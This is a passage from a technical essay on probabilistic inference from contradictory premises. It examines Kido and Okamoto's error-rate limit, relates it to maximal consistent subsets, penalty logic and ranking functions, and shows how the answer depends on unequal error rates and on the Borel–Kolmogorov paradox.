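The reports of w and not-w have no effect. In every world one of them is true and the other is false, so together they contribute the same factor, ε(1−ε), which cancels. For every ε strictly between 0 and 1, the three reports therefore give the same probability of rain as the report r alone. Kido and Okamoto prove a general version, in which any sentence keeps its prior probability in the limit given α and not-α. For example, a report that the road is wet and another that it is not do not change the probability that the moon is made of cheese. Kido and Okamoto count a sentence as a consequence of the premises if its probability reaches some threshold. With a threshold above one half, no premises have both a sentence and its negation as consequences, so explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails every sentence, fails.

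### The gap at zero

The value at ε = 0 is undefined because the numerator and the normalising sum are both 0. For every positive ε, the two share a factor of ε, and dividing both by it leaves their ratio unchanged. Similarly, the fraction 5x/x equals 5 for every x except 0, where it is 0/0. Mathematicians call such a gap *removable* because exactly one value fills it without a jump. The gap in 1/x at 0 is not removable, since 1/x grows without bound as x approaches 0 from above.

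In Kido's graph of P(r | r, w, not-w), an open circle marks the missing point at the end of the curve. Kido concludes that only a limit can give the probability, not substitution. This is true of the original fraction, but after cancellation, substituting ε = 0 gives 0.4/0.4 = 1, the same value as the limit.

A removable gap arises only when the premises have probability zero. Kido and Okamoto compute P(r|w) with the same prior, and its denominator is 0.5 at every error rate. In terms of μ, P(r|w) = (0.4μ² − 0.5μ + 0.4)/0.5, which is 0.548 at μ = 0.9. Substituting μ = 1 gives 0.6, which equals both the limit and the value that the ratio definition gave for the probability of rain given a wet road.

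### Why the error belongs between the world and the premise

The weight formula shows why changing the prior could not help. Each weight is a prior multiplied by one factor per premise. When ε is 0 and the premises are contradictory, every world has at least one factor of 0, so its weight is 0 whatever its prior. If ε is positive, those factors are positive too.

A report that the road is wet and a report that it is dry can both occur in any world if one of them is mistaken. With Kido's prior and an error rate of 1%, the probability of receiving the reports r, w and not-w together is about 0.004. This is small but not zero, so the ratio definition applies unchanged, as it does at every positive ε. This is the same step as with the two moisture sensors, except that ε stands in for error rates that nobody has measured.

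Kido justifies the limit by saying that it allows for "a very tiny chance of the formula being true". For a contradiction, this has to mean a tiny chance that both sentences come out as true, not that the contradiction itself is true, because no error rate makes the road both wet and dry.

The construction therefore needs w and not-w to have separate readings, though this is hard to see in Kido's notation. Kido shows that "w comes out false" and "not-w comes out true" have the same probability in every world, and from then on writes one for the other. If they were the same event, w and not-w could not both come out true, and the normalising sum would be zero at every error rate. *A Simple Generative Model of Logical Reasoning and Statistical Learning* (Kido, 2023) defines the sentences as a multiset, a collection that can contain the same item more than once, which fits the idea that each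 occurrence has its own reading.

The single premise "w and not-w" is false in all four worlds, so every world's weight is multiplied by the same factor ε, which cancels and leaves the prior. Bergstra's "safe" convention stipulates the prior whenever the denominator is zero, so it agrees with the limit for a single self-contradictory sentence. The conjunction "r and w and not-w" also leaves r at its prior probability of 0.4, whereas listing the three premises separately gives r probability 1. The limit therefore depends on how one divides the premises into sentences.

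### Why the limit always exists

The cancellation works for every finite list of premises with a common error rate. Suppose there are n premises and finitely many worlds, and let A be the sentence whose probability we want.

1. For every world with a positive prior, count the premises that are true in it. The counts are whole numbers between 0 and n, so there is a largest one, S.
2. Every weight contains the factor ε at least n−S times. For positive ε, dividing the numerator and the normalising sum by ε^(n−S) leaves their ratio unchanged. A world with count s now has the weight prior × (1−ε)^s × ε^(S−s).
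3. Let ε go to zero. If s equals S, no factor of ε remains and the weight approaches the prior. If s is smaller than S, at least one factor of ε remains and the weight approaches 0.
4. The normalising sum therefore approaches the total prior of the worlds with count S. At least one world has that count and a positive prior, so the total is above zero and the ratio has a limit.

The worlds with count S are the *best worlds*, those that make the largest number of premises true. The limit is the share of their prior that falls on worlds where A is true:

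P(A | premises) = (prior of the best worlds where A is true) / (prior of the best worlds).

Adding noise to the query A doesn't change the limit, since it only adds a factor that approaches 1 where A is true and 0 where A is false. Kido's theorem is the same result, stated in terms of the largest consistent subsets of the premises. Step 2 requires the premises to have the same error rate, because otherwise the powers of ε can't be found by counting false premises.

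If the premises jointly have positive probability, some world with a positive prior makes all n of them true. S is then n, the best worlds are the ones that survive deletion, and the formula is the ratio definition. The formula also gives an ordinary probability function for contradictory premises, since it restricts the prior to the best worlds and rescales it. Different contradictory premises can give different results. Given r, w and not-w, the best worlds are "r only" and "both", so rain has probability 1. Given not-r, w and not-w, the best worlds are "neither" and "w only", so rain has probability 0.

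The limit can be a poor guide to the right probability at a realistic error rate. Suppose the reports come from a desert where it rains on one day in a thousand. If the error rate is 1%, the formula from the previous example, with 0.001 and 0.999 in place of 0.4 and 0.6, makes the probability of rain about 9%, because false reports of rain are much more common there than rain. At an error rate of 0.01%, the probability is about 91%. In the limit it is 1, as it would be for any positive prior. Sending ε to zero amounts to assuming that errors are rarer than anything else one considers possible. The prior still determines the relative probabilities of the worlds that make the most premises true, but the probability of any other world goes to zero, however high its prior.

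### Worlds that have never occurred

The proof counts only worlds with a positive prior. Kido calls these worlds *possible* and all others *impossible*. Kido's priors are frequencies, so a world missing from the data is impossible even if it contains no contradiction.

One of Kido's examples assigns prior probabilities of 0.9 to "neither", 0.1 to "w only" and 0 to the two worlds with rain. The premises are r, w, "if r then w" and not-w. The world "both" makes three of them true, but its prior is 0. The two worlds with positive priors each make two premises true, so they tie and keep their priors in the limit. Rain therefore has probability 0, even though r is one of the premises.

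If a tiny amount of prior, δ, moves from "neither" to "both", the best world becomes "both", because it makes three premises true, and rain has probability 1 however small δ is. The answer jumps from 0 to 1 because it depends on the order in which δ and ε go to zero. The probability of rain goes to 0 if δ goes to zero while ε stays fixed, but to 1 if ε goes to zero first. With ten observations, a prior of 0 may only mean that nobody has yet seen rain, yet replacing it with 0.001 can change the answer from 0 to 1.

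Zero priors also matter when the premises are consistent. In the rainy week when the road never dried, not-w had probability 0. Given the single premise not-w, every world with a nonzero prior gets the same factor ε, which cancels, so the limit is the prior and the probability of not-w given not-w is 0. Kido's definition therefore breaks Hájek's principle that a possible proposition has probability 1 given itself. Under this definition, a person who has only ever seen wet roads would disregard a report of a dry one.

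Kido calls reasoning from premises of this kind "parapossible" and argues that it fits human disagreement better than reasoning from contradictions does. If somebody says that Tweety flies because it is a bird, an opponent might reply that Tweety is a penguin. The two statements are logically consistent in a straightforward formalisation, but together they have probability zero because nobody has observed a flying penguin. This seems to describe many arguments well. But the difficulty with δ remains, because data that happen to include no instance of something are weaker evidence than the data on penguins.

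Relying on frequencies also reduces the computation. Thirty basic sentences give more than a billion worlds, but only those in the data have positive weight. *Inference of Abstraction for Human-like Logical Reasoning* (Kido) replaces the sum over worlds with a sum over observations, so the computation grows in proportion to the amount of data. Smoothing the prior by giving every unseen world a little weight would remove the jump between 0 and 0.001, but it would also bring back the billion worlds. *A data-transparent probabilistic model of temporal propositional abstraction* (Kido, 2025) presents limits as a rigorous way to handle the "zero-frequency problem", in which counting gives probability zero to whatever has not occurred yet.

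### Everyone, someone and blame

Until 2025, Kido's published examples of the limit mostly used simple sentences such as r and w. *Inference of abstraction for grounded predicate logic* (Kido, 2025) extends the method to predicate logic, which has names, relations, and words for "every" and "some". A world must then specify which individuals exist, which individual each name refers to, and which relations hold between individuals.

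The running example has two people, the names Alice and Bob, and the relation "blames". Each person may or may not blame each of the two, including themselves, which gives sixteen patterns. The names can attach to the people in two ways, so there are 32 worlds. Twenty observations cover five of them:

| Who blames whom | Observations |
|---|---|
| nobody blames anybody | 7 |
| Alice and Bob blame each other | 4 |
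| Alice blames herself and Bob | 6 |
| both blame Bob | 1 |
| each blames only themselves | 2 |

The premise "Alice blames Bob and Alice does not blame Bob" is false in all 32 worlds. Kido asks for the probability, given this premise, of the world in which the two blame each other. Without errors, the answer is 0/0. With errors, every world gets the factor ε, which cancels and leaves the prior, 4/20 or 0.2. The calculation is the same as for "w and not-w", despite the richer language.

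A harder case has three premises: everyone blames someone, everyone has someone who blames them, and someone blames everyone. They are consistent, since all three hold if both people blame both people. But that world isn't among the twenty observations, so its prior is 0 and the ratio definition gives no answer. Two premises are true in three of the observed worlds: the one with mutual blame (4 observations), the one where Alice blames both people (6), and the one where each person blames only themselves (2). Alice blames Bob in the first two, so the probability that she blames him is 10/12, or 5/6, in the limit. One more observation, of everyone blaming everyone, would have made it 1.

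The existence proof assumed finitely many worlds, but predicate logic can have infinitely many. The proof still works with Kido's priors, because a finite set of observations can support only finitely many worlds. All other worlds have weight zero at every error rate.

### What Kido proves, tests and conjectures

In the limit, conditional probabilities agree with ordinary conditioning where it is defined, have a value for every finite list of premises, and don't lead to explosion. These mathematical claims are modest and correct, but Kido doesn't prove that a rational person must adopt the resulting values. The case for them is that they extend the ratio definition and look sensible in examples. Kido describes the limit only as "a reasonable alternative" to inferring everything from a contradiction.

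Kido and Okamoto also tested the noisy model by predicting which Titanic passengers survived, using 891 passenger records and averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data. The model was right about 78.5% of passengers, compared with 79.0% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 70.7% for a simpler method called naive Bayes. On a measure of how well a method ranks passengers by their chances of survival, the noisy model came first, with 0.857 against the random forest's 0.844. These results are respectable, but Kido and Okamoto used a fixed error rate μ, chosen by trying six values between 0 and 1 on part of the data, and took no limit. A passenger's recorded age, sex and ticket class also don't contradict one another. The experiment supports weighting past cases by how many features they share with a new one, but it has little bearing on what to believe given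 w and not-w.

The link to the brain is only a motivation. *Bayesian Entailment Hypothesis* (Kido, 2020) begins with the hypothesis that the brain is a Bayesian machine, meaning that it combines prior expectations with incoming evidence according to the rules of probability. Because logic is a product of human brains, Kido finds it natural to suppose that there is a Bayesian procedure for logical entailment too. The later papers support the hypothesis with examples from perception. In the Kanizsa illusion, most people see a white triangle whose edges aren't in the picture, supposedly because past experience leads the brain to expect one. Cats choose to sit in an illusory square as often as in a real one. These findings about vision don't show that people reason from contradictory reports by letting an error rate go to zero, and Kido leaves the model's neuroscientific validity to future work.

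Kido and Okamoto also have a practical motivation: they want a knowledge base to grow without someone having to remove every contradiction. A program that used the limit could keep answering questions, and its answers to queries unrelated to the contradiction would often stay the same. This use doesn't depend on whether brains work the same way, but the program would need a prior and a reason to regard all its premises as equally reliable.

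## What the limit computes: the largest consistent parts of the premises

As the error rate goes to zero, only the worlds in which a largest consistent part of the premises is true keep any weight, and the prior determines how that weight is divided among them. Logic alone is enough to identify these worlds. Logicians were drawing conclusions from the consistent parts of contradictory premises by 1970, fifty years before Kido and Okamoto took their limit, so much of what the limit computes was already known under other names.

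### Best worlds and consistent subsets

A *maximal consistent subset* of the premises is a consistent subset that becomes inconsistent if any other premise is added. It is *cardinality-maximal* if no consistent subset has more members. The premises r, w and not-w have two maximal consistent subsets, {r, w} and {r, not-w}. Both have two members, so both are cardinality-maximal.

Kido proves that, if every world has a positive prior, the limit is the prior conditioned on the worlds in which every member of at least one cardinality-maximal consistent subset of the premises is true. All other worlds get probability zero, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Since the limit conditions the prior on the best worlds, the proof only has to show that the best worlds are exactly these worlds.

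1. Take any world and collect the premises that are true in it. The collection is consistent, since this world makes all of it true. So no world makes more premises true than the largest consistent subset contains.
2. Let k be the size of the largest consistent subset. Because the subset is consistent, some world makes all k members true. The best worlds are therefore those that make exactly k premises true.
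3. If a world makes exactly k premises true, those premises form a cardinality-maximal subset. Conversely, a world that makes every member of a cardinality-maximal subset true has a count of k, so it is a best world.

A sentence therefore has probability 1 in the limit exactly when every cardinality-maximal subset entails it. If they all entail A, then A is true in every best world, so its probability is 1. If one of them doesn't entail A, then A is false in some best world. That world has positive prior probability, so the probability of A is below 1.

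The theorem also explains why the single premise "w and not-w" left the prior unchanged. The only consistent subset of the premises is the empty set. Every world satisfies the empty set, so conditioning on it excludes no worlds.

When some worlds have a prior of zero, Kido replaces consistent subsets with "possible" ones, whose members are all true in some world with a positive prior. One example has six premises: it rains, the sprinkler is on, the ground is wet if the sprinkler is on, it is hot, the ground is wet, and the ground is not wet. The largest consistent subset drops only the last premise, which would make both rain and the sprinkler certain. But the data contain no hot day with wet ground on which it rained while the sprinkler was on. The largest "possible" subsets therefore have four members, one with rain and one with the sprinkler. Heat and wet ground are still certain, but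 the probability of rain depends on how often each situation occurred in the data.

### Four premises about rain

Kido's main example adds the rule "if r then w" to the three reports about the weather.

| World | r | w | if r then w | not-w | Premises true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | false | false | true | true | 2 |
| w only | false | true | true | false | 2 |
| r only | true | false | false | true | 2 |
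| both | true | true | true | false | 3 |

There are three maximal consistent subsets: {r, w, if r then w}, {r, not-w} and {if r then w, not-w}. Only the first, with three members, is cardinality-maximal, and only the world "both" satisfies it. Rain and a wet road therefore have probability 1 in the limit, for any prior that gives "both" nonzero probability. With Kido's prior, "both" has probability 0.79 at an error rate of 10% and 0.98 at 1%.

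Without the rule, {r, w} and {r, not-w} tie, and the probability of a wet road is the prior share of "both" among the two rainy worlds, 0.3/0.4 or 0.75. The rule breaks the tie in favor of w, because we can keep every other premise if we give up not-w, but must give up two of them to keep it.

### Rescher and Manor's consequences

The two smaller subsets, {r, not-w} and {if r then w, not-w}, don't affect the limit. *On inference from inconsistent premisses* (Rescher and Manor, 1970) uses all the maximal consistent subsets and defines two kinds of consequence. A *weak consequence* follows from at least one of them, and an *inevitable consequence* follows from every one.

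In the rain example, each maximal consistent subset is true in exactly one world, so the consequences are easy to count among the sixteen logically different sentences that can be built from r and w.

| Kind of consequence | Condition | How many of the sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| weak | true in "neither", "r only" or "both" | 14 |
| certain in the limit | true in "both" | 8 |
| inevitable | true in "neither", "r only" and "both" | 2 |

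The fourteen weak consequences include both rain and no rain. The two inevitable consequences are the logical truth and "if w then r", which says that if the road is wet, it rained. The second is the only informative one. It is the converse of the rule and is not among the four premises, none of which is inevitable.

Rescher and Manor judged weak consequence too broad, because it can include contradictory statements, and inevitable consequence too narrow. They proposed a middle way: prefer some maximal consistent subsets to others, and accept whatever follows from all the preferred ones. The limit applies one such criterion, preferring the subsets with the most members.

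Konieczny, Marquis and Vesic (2018), in *New Inference Relations from Maximal Consistent Subsets*, give a larger example of how little inevitable consequence can yield. Someone has collected six messages about a new car from magazines, websites and friends:

1. It has a six-cylinder engine.
2. It has a manual gearbox.
3. It has a turbo, and a car with six cylinders is not a sports car.
4. It has low fuel consumption and no manual gearbox.
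5. It is a sports car without a manual gearbox. Sports cars don't have low fuel consumption, and cars with six cylinders don't have four-wheel drive.
6. It has four-wheel drive and no manual gearbox. Cars with four-wheel drive don't have low fuel consumption, and cars with six cylinders have no turbo.

The maximal consistent subsets are {1, 5}, {1, 6}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. None of the six messages follows from all five subsets, so only weak "either … or" statements are inevitable. The limit keeps the three subsets with three members. Message 3 is in all three, so the turbo is certain. The number of cylinders remains open, because {3, 5, 6} implies that the engine doesn't have six.

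Konieczny and colleagues instead score each message by the number of maximal consistent subsets that contain it, and prefer the subsets whose messages have the highest total score. {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4} each score 8 and {3, 5, 6} scores 7, so they conclude that the car has six cylinders. This method gives more weight to messages that are compatible with many others, whereas the limit weights all messages equally.

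Counting members can also give strange results. *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens 2003) treats each premise as everything that one participant in a discussion has said. If two participants agree and the other 98 each contradict everybody else, the two who agree determine the outcome, and the limit also gives their statements probability 1 for any positive prior. But at least 98 of the 100 statements are false, so there seems to be little reason to assume that errors are rare in this group. At an error rate of 98%, the Bayes factor would favour a world with one true statement over a world with two by 49 to 1.

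### Priorities and cardinality

In the 1993 conference paper *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues studied inference from the largest consistent subsets and added priorities. Their *lexicographic* inference sorts the premises into levels and prefers the consistent subset that keeps the most premises from the top level, breaking ties by counting at the next level, and so on down. A single premise at a higher level outweighs any number at lower levels.

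Suppose somebody standing on the road reports not-w, so we put it alone in the top level, above r, w and "if r then w". Only "neither" and "r only" make not-w true. They tie because each also makes one lower premise true. Kido's prior gives "neither" four times the weight of "r only", so the probability of rain falls from 1 to 0.2. If we also put the rule in the top level, only "neither" makes both top premises true, and the probability of rain is 0.

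Several earlier methods, including possibilistic logic, drop every premise that isn't ranked above the contradiction, even one unrelated to it. For example, if w and not-w are both at the top level, a lower-ranked report of rain, r, is lost. Benferhat and colleagues call this the "drowning effect", describe it as a weakened form of explosion, and wanted to avoid it. Lexicographic inference keeps r because r still counts at its own level.

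Another reason to count members, instead of accepting only what follows from every maximal consistent subset, is that inevitable consequence violates *rational monotony*. Suppose someone has concluded A and then learns for certain that B is true, where they hadn't ruled B out. It seems reasonable that they should still conclude A, and this is what rational monotony requires. In the rain example, "if w then r" is inevitable, and "not both r and w" isn't ruled out, since "r and w" isn't inevitable. But if we learn for certain that r and w are not both true, {w, if r then w} becomes one of the maximal subsets compatible with what we know. Together with what we learned, it implies that the road is wet without rain, so "if w then r" is no longer inevitable.

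The limit satisfies rational monotony. If A is true in all the best worlds and B is true in some of them, then learning B for certain leaves exactly the best worlds where B is true, and A is true in all of those. Benferhat and colleagues found that lexicographic inference also satisfies rational monotony, while the version that compares subsets by inclusion fails even a weaker form of it.

### Costs and ranks

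Another way to choose among worlds is to give each premise a penalty, add up the penalties of the premises that are false in each world, and prefer the worlds with the lowest total. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex developed this method, called penalty logic, in *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory* (1994), and credit the idea to Gadi Pinkas's work of 1991. If each penalty is 1, the total is the number of false premises, and the worlds with the lowest total are the best worlds.

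Unlike priorities, penalties allow several minor premises to outweigh a major one. For example, not-w could have a penalty of 5, and each of the other three premises could have one of two penalties.

| World | False premises | Cost if the others are 3 each | Cost if the others are 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | r, w | 6 | 4 |
| w only | r, not-w | 8 | 7 |
| r only | w, if r then w | 6 | 4 |
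| both | not-w | 5 | 5 |

With a penalty of 3, "both" has the lowest total penalty, so not-w is rejected. With a penalty of 2, "neither" and "r only" tie for the lowest total, so not-w is kept. Under lexicographic inference with not-w at the top level, "both" could never be selected.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues connect penalties to noisy reports by showing that a penalty can be read as minus the logarithm of the probability that a source is unreliable. The probabilities of independent failures multiply, so the penalties add. In Kido's model, giving a premise with penalty α the error rate ε^α makes each world's weight shrink in proportion to its prior times ε raised to the total penalty of the premises it violates. Only the worlds with the lowest total penalty then keep positive probability as ε goes to zero. Penalty logic has no prior, so when several worlds tie for the lowest total,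 it accepts what is true in all of them and assigns no probability to the rest.

Ranking functions, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, keep only the exponent of ε. Goldszmidt and Pearl's 1992 paper *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* explains a rank as the lowest power of ε in a probability. A sentence with rank 0 isn't surprising, one with rank 1 is surprising, one with rank 2 is very surprising, and so on. With ranks, the rules of probability become simpler arithmetic.

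| With probabilities | With ranks |
|---|---|
| add the probabilities of the worlds where a sentence is true | take the lowest rank among those worlds |
| multiply | add |
| divide by the probability of the evidence | subtract the rank of the evidence |

Suppose all four worlds start at rank 0, and each report that is false in a world adds 1 to that world's rank. After the reports r, w, "if r then w" and not-w, the world "both" has rank 1 and the other three have rank 2. The rank of the reports together is the lowest of these, 1. Subtracting it from each world's rank leaves "both" at 0 and the others at 1. "No rain" therefore has rank 1, so one believes that there is rain.

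Ranks don't remove the original difficulty with contradictions. A contradiction has infinite rank, so conditioning on it would mean subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined, like dividing zero by zero. Goldszmidt and Pearl define conditional ranks only for conditions that are true in some world. The calculation above works because each report has its own rank, just as Kido's works because each report has its own error rate.

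Ranks also lose the coefficients of the powers of ε. Given r, w and not-w, both "the road is wet" and "the road is dry" have rank 0, so one believes neither, whereas the limit gives probability 0.75 to a wet road. Taking the limit amounts to choosing the best worlds by rank and then comparing them by their prior probabilities.

In *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994), Darwiche and Goldszmidt tested how well ranks approximate probabilities when ε isn't close to zero. They took a probabilistic model for diagnosing a car that won't start, converted its probabilities to ranks and compared how the two methods ordered six possible faults. With ε at 0.2, the orders agreed for all eight combinations of evidence, apart from ties. With ε at 0.02, ranks swapped the two most probable faults in three of the eight, because the coarser scale gave the same rank to probabilities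 whose differences mattered. Ranks also produced firmer beliefs than the probabilities did. The test used a single model with consistent evidence, but it shows that an answer that holds for infinitely small errors may not hold for ordinary ones.

### Who proved it first

Lang published the probabilistic argument for preferring the largest consistent subsets in 1994, before Kido's papers, in *Syntax-based default reasoning as probabilistic model-based diagnosis*. Lang treats the source of each premise like a machine component that may be faulty. If the source is working, its premise is true, and if it is faulty, the premise may be true or false. Sources fail independently, each with the same small probability ε.

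Contradictory premises can't all come from working sources, so one conditions on the working sources' premises being consistent. For r, w and not-w, the sets {r, w} and {r, not-w} each require one source to fail, and every other consistent set requires at least two failures. The probabilities of {r, w} and {r, not-w} therefore each approach 1/2. Lang proves in general that if there are p cardinality-maximal consistent subsets, the probability of each approaches 1/p and the probability of every smaller one approaches 0. The degree of belief in a sentence is the total probability of the subsets that entail it. It approaches 1 exactly when every cardinality-maximal consistent subset entails the sentence, the same condition as in Kido's theorem.

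The two methods differ on sentences that are less than certain, because Lang's method has no prior over worlds. The car example has 64 worlds, and seven of them are best worlds. Four of these satisfy {1, 2, 3}, two satisfy {1, 3, 4} and one satisfies {3, 5, 6}. The results below assume that all 64 worlds have the same prior.

| Claim | Probability in the limit | Lang's belief in the claim | Lang's belief in its negation |
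|---|---|---|---|
| turbo | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| six cylinders | 6/7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| manual gearbox | 4/7 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| four-wheel drive | 4/7 | 1/3 | 0 |

The methods disagree about whether the car is more likely to have a manual gearbox. Lang gives each of the three subsets the same probability, and only {1, 2, 3} includes the manual gearbox. With equal priors for all worlds, the limit favours {1, 2, 3} because it leaves the most open, both the fuel consumption and the four-wheel drive. That is a questionable reason to believe in a manual gearbox, though a realistic prior for cars could remove the effect. Lang's beliefs in a statement and its negation also don't have to add up to 1. Two of the subsets leave four-wheel drive undetermined, so two thirds of the belief supports neither having it nor lacking it.

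Lang says the paper offers no new way of reasoning. It combines known links between several fields and adds the assumption that the premises fail independently and with very small probability. Johan de Kleer had already used equal, very small failure probabilities in 1990 to diagnose faulty devices. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, the computer scientist Daniel Lehmann and Benferhat and colleagues each proposed the lexicographic method independently. In *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, Lehmann developed it for rules that have exceptions. Lang cites a 1992 version of that paper.

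In the same year, Kyburg's *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* combined maximal consistent subsets with counts of worlds. A conclusion is acceptable if it holds in almost all the worlds of each maximal consistent subset, where "almost all" is a fixed share that depends on the situation. The method uses no limit and does not favor larger subsets, so a conclusion must meet this condition even in the smallest maximal consistent subset.

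In 2020, Kido and Okamoto started from a probability distribution over worlds and took the limit of an ordinary conditional probability. They proved the result for worlds with equal priors. Kido extended it in 2022 to any prior without zeros and stated it in terms of cardinality-maximal subsets, and the 2024 version also covers priors with zeros. Lang was therefore the first to give the criterion of certainty, and Kido and Okamoto were the first to give the graded probabilities that come from conditioning a prior on the best worlds.

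### Computing the answer without a limit

The limit depends only on the best worlds and their priors, so one can compute it by finding those worlds, without using an error rate or taking a limit. Whether the definition still needs the limit is a separate question.

The difficult step is finding the largest number of premises that can be true together, a problem computer scientists call *maximum satisfiability*. One can solve it by repeatedly asking "can at least k of the premises be true together?" and halving the range of k each time. A hundred premises take about seven questions. Checking whether A is certain takes one more question, which is whether some world with the highest count makes A false. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report that penalty logic is computationally among the easiest of the comparable methods, though they still consider it too slow for some practical uses.

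Each question can be very hard, however. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues show this with the problem of finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network. Each person has a premise "this person is in the group", and each pair of people who don't know each other has a premise "these two are not both in the group". They make the second kind of premise inviolable, but it can also have the same penalty as the first, because removing one person from a forbidden pair then never increases the total penalty. The best worlds determine the size of the largest group. This problem is NP-hard, so every known method that solves all cases can need vastly more computation as the network grows.

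Ranking worlds takes less computation if a world's rank depends only on the most serious rule it breaks. Goldszmidt and Pearl show that a query then takes a number of consistency checks proportional to the logarithm of the number of rules, and that each check is fast if the rules have a simple "if these, then that" form. A related method that adds up the broken rules is NP-hard even for rules of this form. The limit also adds up false premises, and the premises in the network example are equally simple, so restricting premises to this form doesn't make the limit easy to compute.

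Computing a probability between 0 and 1 takes more work than establishing certainty, because one has to add up the priors of all the best worlds instead of finding a single one. Kido's data-based prior avoids both problems, because only the worlds in the data have any weight. With ten observations and four premises, forty checks are enough to count the true premises in every observation. The probability of A is then the share of the observations with the highest count in which A is true.

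## How the answer depends on the error rates and on the wording of the premises

Kido gives every premise the same error rate and treats each sentence as one report that is right or wrong as a whole. The list of premises doesn't determine either choice, and other choices can lead to a different limit. Mathematicians have known since at least 1933 that the answer can also depend on how the limit is taken when the evidence is possible but has probability zero.

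### A random point on a great circle

Suppose a point is equally likely to land anywhere on a globe, and we learn that it landed on the great circle made up of the Greenwich meridian and the meridian opposite it. We want the probability that it lies within 30° of the equator. A circle has no area, so the evidence has probability zero and the ratio definition gives 0/0. Two reasonable ways of approximating the circle give different answers. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, named after Kolmogorov and the French mathematician Émile Borel.

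One way is to widen the circle into a ribbon of constant width. Every degree of the circle then has an equal share of the ribbon's area. An arc from pole to pole covers 180°, and 60° of that lies within 30° of the equator, so the probability approaches 1/3 as the ribbon narrows. The other way is to take all points whose longitude is within a small angle of the circle. These form two wedges that are widest at the equator and narrow to a point at each pole. Half their area lies within 30° of the equator, so the probability is 1/2, however thin the wedges are.

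In *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too*, Meehan and Zhang (2020) give a version about speeds. Two projectiles bounce off two obstacles, and each speed is independently equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre per second. Given that the speeds are equal, how probable is it that they exceed half a metre per second? If we approximate "equal" by "differing by very little", the limit is 1/2. If we approximate it by "having a ratio close to 1", the limit is 3/4, because 0.91 and 0.90 have a ratio close to 1 while 0.02 and 0.01, which differ by the same amount, don't. By changing the scale on which we measure speed, we can get any probability.

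Meehan and Zhang conclude that two attractive assumptions conflict. One is that the description of the set-up determines the probability. The other is that conditions that necessarily hold together give the same conditional probability. For physical chances, they give up the first. Popper functions don't remove the conflict, because for every value that some limit produces, some Popper function assigns it.

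*Conditioning using conditional expectations* (2016) reaches the milder conclusion that this is a "pseudo-paradox", because the two values for the circle answer different conditioning questions. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, likewise say that the trouble arises only for an isolated event. Someone who measures longitude conditions on a quantity that could have taken many values, and gets one distribution for each of them. Averaging these distributions gives back the original distribution over the globe, so they can be checked against it. A distribution for a single isolated circle can't be checked this way, and Yan and colleagues think we shouldn't even hope to define it.

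Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, also proves that limits of this sort never yield a complete probability distribution. In the dart example, every stage of the approximation gives probability 0 to the dart having hit exactly 1/4 or 3/4, because two points have no length. The limit is therefore also 0, even though this is the event we are conditioning on. The error-rate limit doesn't have this problem when there are finitely many worlds, because the limit of a finite sum is the sum of the limits.

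Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, keep the limit and ask the user to state a measure of distance along with the prior. Distance along the surface of the globe gives 1/3, and distance on a flat chart of latitude and longitude gives 1/2. They tested this by simulating the tracking of a rotating body, with 2,000 runs at each noise level. The 90% intervals were accurate when the analyst used the distance in which the instrument's errors were uniform, and could be inaccurate otherwise. Neither distance was better in general, because the choice depends on how the measurement errors behave, which the original problem does not specify.

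### Unequal error rates

For contradictory reports, the missing information is how often each of them is false. Suppose that the report w has error rate c₁ε and the report not-w has error rate c₂ε, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. On a wet road the second report is the false one, and on a dry road the first is. The weights are

- wet: P(w) × (1 − c₁ε) × c₂ε
- dry: P(not-w) × c₁ε × (1 − c₂ε)

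Dividing both by ε and then letting ε go to zero gives

P(w | w, not-w) = P(w)c₂ / (P(w)c₂ + P(not-w)c₁).

Kido's prior gives a wet road probability 0.5, so the answer depends entirely on the error rates.

| Error rate of "wet" | Error rate of "not wet" | Probability of a wet road in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 0.5 |
| ε | 3ε | 0.75 |
| 3ε | ε | 0.25 |
| ε | 99ε | 0.99 |
| ε² | ε | 1 |
| ε | ε² | 0 |

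Both error rates go to zero in every row, so letting the premises become certain doesn't determine the answer. For any t between 0 and 1, setting c₂/c₁ to t/(1 − t) gives the answer t.

In the last two rows the rates shrink at different orders. An error of size ε² becomes infinitely rarer than one of size ε, so in the limit the more reliable report is certain to be right, for any prior other than 0 or 1. Saad describes a similar effect in a program that tosses a fair coin, then observes two exact readings of continuous quantities after one result and only one after the other. If each reading has to match to within ε, the first branch has a probability proportional to ε² and the second to ε, so in the limit the second is certain.

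The limit may also not exist. Let "wet" have error rate ε and "not wet" have error rate ε(2 + sin(1/ε)). Both rates go to zero, but the second keeps oscillating between one and three times the first, so the probability of a wet road oscillates between about 0.5 and 0.75. The earlier proof that the limit always exists applies only when the premises have the same error rate.

The answer about rain is much more stable. Given r, w and not-w, let a be the error rate of w and b that of not-w. Leaving out factors that approach 1, the rainy worlds together weigh 0.1a + 0.3b, and the worlds without rain weigh (0.4a + 0.2b) times the error rate of r. The second weight is at most four times the error rate of r times the first, so the probability of rain goes to 1 however a and b shrink. Only the answer about the road depends on how a and b compare. The probability of "wet" is 0.75 if the two rates are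 equal and 0.9 if "not wet" is three times as error-prone as "wet".

If we know the error rates, we don't need the limit. With sensors that err 1% and 3% of the time, the ratio definition gives a 75.4% probability that the road is wet, close to the 75% limit for error rates of ε and 3ε. With error rates of 10% and 30%, the probability is 79.4%.

### Joining and splitting the premises

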